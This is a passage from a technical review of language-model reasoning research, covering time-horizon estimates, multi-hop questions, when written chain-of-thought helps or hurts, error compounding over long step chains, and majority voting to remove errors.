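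The researchers had trouble turning the results into a time horizon, because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the tests, leaving few failures to fit a curve to. Using the 31 short-answer tests alone, they got a horizon of 2.5 hours. They then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 18.7 minutes.

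A reader objected that the assumption didn't follow from the data. The researchers answered that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that changing the number and length of the imaginary tests gave typical estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. They believe Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

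The time horizon can be estimated from the competition problems alone, without imaginary tests. This gives 15 or 24 minutes, depending on the statistical method, whereas Greenblatt's nine-month doubling time would have predicted about 7 minutes by then. Horizons for the other tests range from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from an AI agent's actions. Astra also made no errors in following chains of up to ten lookups when the prompt contained the entries. Under the rules of Tian and colleagues, five layers would be enough for that.

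In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, and so wrote 24 new questions. Several extend the same chain. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out first.

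| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "Einstein's birthplace" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three when some of the facts are fairly rare. The numbers are rough because they come from only 20 or 50 attempts per question, and the gap between 70 and 62 percent could easily be chance. A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra's horizon on maths problems is a poor guide to how well it will answer them.

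Astra may also run some of its layers repeatedly within a single pass, which would make the pass deeper than an ordinary one. Raschka discusses rumours of this in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, and Subramani suspects that it explains much of the improvement.

### What a success rate of one half means

The fit that gives Astra a horizon of 18.7 minutes also predicts frequent failures on much shorter tasks. Its exponent a is about 0.55, so the predicted success rate changes slowly with task length. The rate is 50 percent at 18.7 minutes and 41 percent at 37 minutes, and it reaches 80 percent only when tasks are as short as 1.5 minutes. For 99 percent, they would have to be about 0.3 seconds long.

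That last number is extrapolated far beyond the data, and it mainly shows that one curve can't describe such different tests. Astra answered almost every question correctly on some tests, but only 31 percent of the sudoku questions and 24 percent of the crossword questions. The kind of question matters more to a user than how long it would take a person to answer.

A success rate of one half could also mean either that the model fails the same questions every time or that its answers vary between attempts. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as consistency. The Astra researchers saw almost no variation when the model answered the same question again. Greenblatt found an extreme case with two questions that Leo Gao had posed in 2023. Opus 4.5 gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. When asked for the element whose atomic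 number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, it was wrong in all 128. A user who asked again would get the same mistake and could take the agreement as confirmation. On Subramani's question about Ulm, however, Astra was right in 31 of 50 attempts, so a user who asked only once had a good chance of getting a wrong answer even though the model could produce the right one.

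## Which tasks gain from written reasoning?

Claude Opus 4.5 solved twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write out its reasoning first. Written reasoning helps much less on most other kinds of question, and on some of them models do worse with it. Researchers measure the effect by giving the same model the same questions twice, asking it once to answer directly and once to work through the problem first.

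### Three models and five benchmarks

Kurtulush compared three open models from 2024 on five common benchmarks. GSM8K has school maths word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH has harder competition problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and HumanEval tasks involve writing short Python programs. Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, except on HumanEval, which has 164.

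Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks and 64 on MATH, too few to write out much working. The limit with written reasoning was 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
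| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points in maths and 0 to 5 on the knowledge tests. In coding, the effect ranged from a loss of 29 points to a gain of 23.

Kurtulush had registered the predictions publicly in May 2026, after seeing only a few of the results. One prediction, that written steps would lower scores on MMLU, was wrong. An early draft had seemed to confirm it because of a bug in the scoring program, which took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the model's answer. When models reason in writing, they often list all the options first, so the program recorded many of their answers as A. A second bug had put the larger Qwen model's direct score on HumanEval at 15.9 percent instead of 62.2, because stray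 formatting markers made correct programs crash.

The coding results are still the weakest evidence. A program doesn't fit into 32 tokens, so direct answers were allowed 256, and the model could use the lines it had already written as it wrote the next. HumanEval therefore compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. The smaller Qwen model also beat the larger one at writing code directly, which suggests that the prompt or the answer format still affects these scores. Kurtulush calls the smaller model's 29-point loss genuine but unexplained.

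### Problems with more steps

Kurtulush also sorted the problems by how many steps they need. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, in percent:

| Steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

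As the number of steps rises, accuracy falls steeply without written reasoning but hardly changes with it. Only 14 GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, so 7.1 percent is a single correct answer. Kurtulush's explanation is that a forward pass can do only a limited amount of serial computation, and that writing moves the rest into the text.

The pattern fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the model ran out of layers. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, yet its accuracy on GSM8K already drops sharply at four to six steps. Accuracy would also fall if each step had its own risk of error. A model with an 80 percent chance of getting each step right would solve 64 percent of two-step problems and 26 percent of six-step problems, no matter how many unused layers it had.

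The step counts are also rough. For GSM8K they come from the calculations in the official solutions, but for MATH they come from the number of equations, and a problem with many equations may be harder in other ways. For HumanEval, the breakdown by depth averages to 15.9 percent, the score before the correction, so only the two maths benchmarks support the pattern.

To derive the predictions, Kurtulush assigned each benchmark a type of computation and a depth class. A second rater, the language model Gemma 2 27B, then labelled 964 questions by type. It agreed with Kurtulush on 96 percent of the GSM8K questions but only 4.3 percent of those from HumanEval and 1.5 percent of those from ARC-Challenge. Overall agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the registered target of 0.7. Kurtulush replies that the predictions depend on the depth classes, not on the types.

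Those classes are questionable too. The study classifies both maths benchmarks as P-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in P. But addition, multiplication and division all lie in TC0, and so does any fixed number of them in a row. A problem with at most eight such operations therefore doesn't need depth that grows with the input.

The models may have seen some of the test questions in training. Kurtulush checked this for maths by repeating the GSM8K test with new names and numbers. Reasoning still raised scores by 60 to 65 points, so memorised answers can't explain the gains. The knowledge tests weren't checked this way. The models got 69 to 95 percent of those questions right without reasoning, perhaps partly from memory, which left little room for improvement.

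### Evidence from 110 papers

In a much larger study, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) had already found this contrast between maths and knowledge. They searched the papers of three research conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 percent with written reasoning and 56.1 percent without it.

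They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On MMLU, up to 95 percent of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. An equals sign is a crude marker of maths, but the result shows that an average gain on a mixed benchmark can come almost entirely from a small group of questions.

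Sprague and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. For example, if an estimate of 48 people is 20 percent too high, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. They had models write the plan as a short program and then either give the answer at once, work through the program in writing, or have a computer run it. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain, and most of it came from carrying out the plan in writing. Running the program on a computer usually worked better still. These results come closer to being evidence about serial computation than the overall gains do, because the model already had the method and only had to follow it.

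### Switching reasoning on and off

All of these models reasoned only because they were prompted to. Many newer models are hybrids, trained both to reason at length and to answer without reasoning, and a user can switch between the two modes. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in their results can't come from a difference in knowledge.

For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote 820 new problems and kept them private until the tests were over, so no model could have trained on them. They scored each combination of model and setting on an ability scale, where the best and worst were about 3 units apart. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with reasoning off and 0.17 at a medium reasoning level, a gain of about a third of that range.

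For models with several reasoning levels, the gain from more reasoning depended on the kind of problem. Going from low to medium added 0.42 units on spatial problems, 0.37 on quantitative problems and 0.17 on problems with a list of constraints to meet. Going from medium to high added 0.26 on logic problems, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on spatial problems and general knowledge. The strongest model, GPT-5.4 Pro, gained only 0.012 from the extra reasoning at its top setting.

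Written reasoning also helps with state tracking, which the theorems single out as hard for a single pass. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to reason beat ordinary versions on state-tracking and recall tasks, often by large margins. But the two versions have different weights, so part of the difference may come from training.

Other tasks gain little or nothing. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested how well three models predict a person's survey answers. Reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 2 points and took 3 to 21 times as long, though two models' predictions tracked the real answers slightly better. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics influenced four hybrid models about as much as sources with plausible ones, whether reasoning was on or off. More steps don't help with this task if the model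 doesn't use them to check the statistics.

In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests simple operations on the letters of words, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with reasoning off and lower with it on. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same either way on the four tasks where scores were already near the maximum. *SyntaxBench* suggests that the reasoning text adds variation in format, which hurts more than it helps on tasks the model has already mastered.

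Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee a single-pass answer, though. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote out steps, and even reconsidered them, with its reasoning mode off. On the AIME'24 competition problems, its outputs were 2.7 times as long as those of an older model without a reasoning mode. A small difference between the modes can therefore mean that the model reasoned in both. Kurtulush's strict token limits avoid this problem, except in coding.

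### Tasks where written reasoning hurts

Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for tasks that written reasoning makes harder in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They predicted that written reasoning would also hurt models on three of these, where they expected the same cause to affect models.

One of these was learning an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Strings that broke the rules were valid ones with one letter changed. Over 4,400 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 percent to 64.4 percent when it reasoned in writing, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Six of the seven other models tested this way also lost accuracy, all by less than 10 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8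 points.

The paper's headline figure is a larger gap of 36.3 points. On 440 of the questions, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0 percent. Written reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because these are two different models. The 23.1-point drop when GPT-4o itself reasoned in writing is better evidence.

In the second task, the model saw a picture of a face and had to choose the same person from five more pictures. The other four showed different people who fitted the same description. All six models did worse with reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent. Two models scored below chance with or without it, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

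The third task was to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, and each vehicle had a unique colour that identified it. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, its score stalled at about eight out of ten, probably because it kept applying the general rule instead of using the correct answers already in its context.

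Liu and colleagues found no such general harm on the other three tasks. GPT-4o was close to guessing on a test of logical consistency, and written reasoning raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of questions. Reasoning made no statistically significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, since they could look up every feature in the prompt, while people had to rely on memory. The researchers admit that reasoning might have lowered accuracy on different versions of these tasks.

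The results show that a bad written procedure can replace a good direct one. A model can recognise a correct string by comparing it with all 15 examples in parallel. If it writes down a wrong rule instead, it then reads that rule back and may follow it. The results don't show what goes wrong inside the models, all of which are now old.

### When longer reasoning is worse

A reasoning model can also go wrong by reasoning for too long. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked very simple questions whose answer was always 2, and surrounded them with distracting information. For example, they might tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and ask how many fruits it has.

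The length of the reasoning was varied in two ways. In one experiment, the models were asked for a set amount of reasoning, starting from none. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80 percent when they were code. As reasoning got longer, OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with mathematical distractors and improved with code distractors.

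In the other experiment, the models chose how long to reason. The researchers drew five answers per question and ranked them by length. On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right 70 percent of the time and its longest were right 30 percent of the time. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1 showed no such decline on this task. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because the decline appears in both experiments.

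When models went wrong, their reasoning text sometimes included the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt. Familiar wording also led to errors. One prompt described a room of people with a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Models treated this as the well-known birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on this question, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

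Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including 8 or 16 examples with real grades largely corrected this. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning.

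They designed most of these tasks to provoke errors, and found that accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so the results don't imply that longer reasoning is usually harmful. Later papers report similarly mixed results on other questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), more reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that a moderate amount of reasoning worked best for questions about what other people believe. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises at first, then falls as the reasoning gets very long.

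### Does a gain mean that depth was the obstacle?

Written reasoning allows a longer chain of dependent steps, but it could also raise accuracy in other ways. The model does more computation in total, adds useful facts to its context, and may answer in a format closer to its training. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of written steps from that of added computation. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation as written reasoning, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

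Questions about a single fact are a useful test because they don't seem to need a chain of steps. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in the passage it came from. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33 percent when asked in different ways. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

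With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had missed when asked directly. The tiny gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may leave out much of this benefit because both knowledge tests show the right answer among the options. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognised the right answer to reversed questions as easily as to ordinary ones.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why written reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

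| Test | No reasoning | Repeated sentence | Real reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The meaningless text produced about three-quarters of the gain on one test and almost nine-tenths on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the effect doesn't come just from switching to reasoning mode. Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra tokens as a way around the depth limit of a single pass. But they supplied the text themselves, so it gave the model more room for parallel computation, as other filler does, without lengthening the possible chain of steps.

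Maths seems to be different. In Greenblatt's tests, filler gave Opus 4.5 only about an eighth of the gain that real reasoning did. The models and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that the content of the steps matters much more in maths, as we would expect if the model needs to build on written results. The result doesn't show that the layers couldn't have done the calculation themselves, since Bai and colleagues got a two-layer model to multiply without written steps by changing its training.

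The content of the reasoning also helps with factual questions, especially when a model gets many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 tries, and by this measure no amount of filler matched real reasoning. The reasoning rarely contained a logical argument. It mostly listed related facts, such as the kings of Nepal when the model had to name the tenth. The researchers then extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length.

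This help depends on the recalled facts being right. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, but comparisons between attempts at the same question still showed a gap.

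## Do longer chains of steps accumulate errors?

Written reasoning lets a model build on its earlier steps, so one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into a general argument against language models in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces one token at a time and reads back what it has written.)

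### The argument from compounding

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. With p = 0.99, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 37 percent. With p = 0.999, it is 90 percent, but it falls to 37 percent over 1,000 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the same formula for H, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

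H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, the chain length H is 69 steps when the per-step accuracy p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times as long. Under this formula, long chains can therefore succeed, but only if the error rate per step is very low.

The argument assumes that every step has the same chance of error regardless of earlier steps, that the model never repairs a mistake, and that every step is essential. Many steps in ordinary prose aren't essential. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors matter mainly at a small share of key tokens. If 50 key tokens in a 1,000-token text each had a 1 percent chance of error and the rest each had a 0.001 percent chance, the whole text would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent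 if every token had a 1 percent chance. But if the number of key tokens grows with the length of the text, success still declines exponentially, only more slowly, and in a long calculation nearly every step is key.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two words is 57.

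In one test, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters ran with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no errors.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so p was not constant. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just one early mistake carried forward.

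To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had similarly reported that models predicted the last digit of a product better when the preceding digits were correct, although the last digit doesn't depend on them.

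Errors in the history made even models with more than 200 billion parameters less accurate, although these models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers and not just likely text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only if those turns contain all the information the task requires.

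The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed at two words when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed about 200 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 1,000. If every step were equally likely to fail, 80 percent accuracy over 1,000 steps would mean about one error in 4,500 steps. The failures at two words are no longer typical of the best models, since GPT-6 Astra followed ten lookups in a row without writing anything.

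### Carrying exact numbers through 196 calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) describes a harder test, in which the open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 calls to simple calculation tools in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit makes the final code wrong.

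With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62 percent) were correct. If each call were 99 percent accurate, we would expect only 14 percent to be correct. A 62 percent success rate corresponds to about 99.75 percent accuracy per call. Another 71 sessions never produced a code, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20 percent, which corresponds to 99.2 percent accuracy per call.

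The errors weren't independent either. Seven of the long runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 of 64, and none of the successful runs did. Success also collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning in the running-total experiment, probably because a running total is a complete record of the task so far, whereas in MD5 the model also has to keep track of the round and rearrange the four numbers after each one.

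Long tasks may often fail because the model loses its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues and had them write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work on individual items.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that long chains collapse comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Towers of Hanoi, the models began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.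 The researchers concluded that the models lack reasoning skills that carry over to harder problems.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. Some models had stopped listing moves and written that the answer would get too long. Some River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat without leaving an actor among other actors' agents, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

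The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and Apple's revised version leaves them out. The models still failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. The objection about length explains less of the failure, because at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a full 12-disc solution, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move on a ten-disc puzzle typically came within the first 100 of its 1,023 moves.

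*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles because some puzzles leave far less room for a wrong choice.

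### Why a small error rate looks like a collapse

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate makes success drop quickly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different curve. In their account, attention gives slightly wrong weight to many similar tokens, and these small deviations add up over the length of the task. The model outputs a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case, where the deviation can go in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy becomes

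a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. The table compares this with p^n for p = 0.99. We chose r so that the two curves agree at seven discs.

| Discs | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 74% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 2% |

Apple's results look more like the noise column, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models. It fitted well in nearly all cases, and p^n did not. When they gave the models a simple rule for each Hanoi move, accuracy still collapsed as it had in Apple's tests. Apple also found that giving models the procedure didn't help. We would expect this too if the errors are slips in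 carrying out the procedure, because instructions add little when a model already has it.

A good fit doesn't prove the proposed cause is right, especially since the researchers can adjust two numbers for each model and task. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. When the prompt made it follow one method, the formula fitted again. Labelling each digit with its place value also made multiplication more accurate, as we would expect if attention to the wrong tokens causes the errors.

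Neither curve explains all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10. Newer models still have the problem to some degree. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro, describes a sharp collapse on long Hanoi puzzles.

### Repairing mistakes

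A model that notices an error can go back and fix it, but p^n doesn't account for this. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps and repairs 80 percent of its errors before they affect the result, 0.2 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 82 percent. If it repairs 19 percent of its errors, the chance rises only to 44 percent.

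Small models seem closer to the lower figure. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to find the errors that Qwen3-8B made in long tasks with tools, and reports that Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19 percent of its wrong steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead and compared whole courses of action recovered much more often.

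Asking a model to check itself isn't a dependable remedy. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new errors while rechecking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, concludes that correction without outside feedback is unreliable. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, right 66 percent of the time, fixed 26.8 percent of its own errors, while the strongest model, right 94 percent of the time, fixed only 16.7 percent, perhaps because the errors a good model still makes are harder to spot. Even if neither model had changed any correct answers to wrong ones, about 25 percent of GPT-3.5's answers would have stayed wrong, compared with 5 percent of the stronger model's.

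### Voting on every step

Another way to remove errors is to run the same step several times and take the most common answer. If each of three attempts is right with probability 0.99 and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

Over 100 steps, voting on each step raises the chance of success from 37 to 97 percent. Voting only on the final answer would be much less effective. Each complete chain is right only 37 percent of the time, so at least two out of three are right only 30 percent of the time. Voting also can't replace written steps. When Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B as many tokens for parallel direct answers as it would have used for reasoning, voting helped only slightly. This agrees with the theory that many short chains can't replace a long one.

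*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every move of the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The system made more than one million moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. The program discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they were wrong more often.

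If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and votes are independent, a required lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At one error per 1,000 answers, roughly the rate observed for short replies, using a single answer per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per step.

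This is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling on the length of chains, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, each position contained everything needed for the next move, and every move had one right answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle into short stages, but without voting, and their model failed at eight discs. *LEAD* (2026) studied long Hanoi and checkers puzzles with the strategy given and found that splitting the task is necessary for stable results. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many important problems can be split into steps this small. They report promising early results on multiplication, where the models, rather than the researchers, divided the work into steps.

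### When the voters share a mistake

Voting removes only errors that differ between attempts. Suppose a model still gets 1 percent of steps wrong, but half of these errors occur on steps where every attempt gives the same wrong answer. A three-way vote then leaves about 0.5 percent of steps wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps is 60 percent instead of 97. Opus 4.5's 128 identical wrong answers to the question about Euler's age are an extreme case because no number of votes would have helped.

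Shared errors appeared even in the million-step run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong much more often when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding suspect answers reduced the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Adding voters helps less and less when their errors are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

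p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters. With ρ = 0.2, fifteen voters reduce the variance only as much as four independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would count for no more than five.

Using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

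A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single model on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

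Taking a majority vote among models that differ more can reduce wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of equally capable models and found that the more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On WorldSense, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the more diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

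## What changes when a model repeats its layers before answering?

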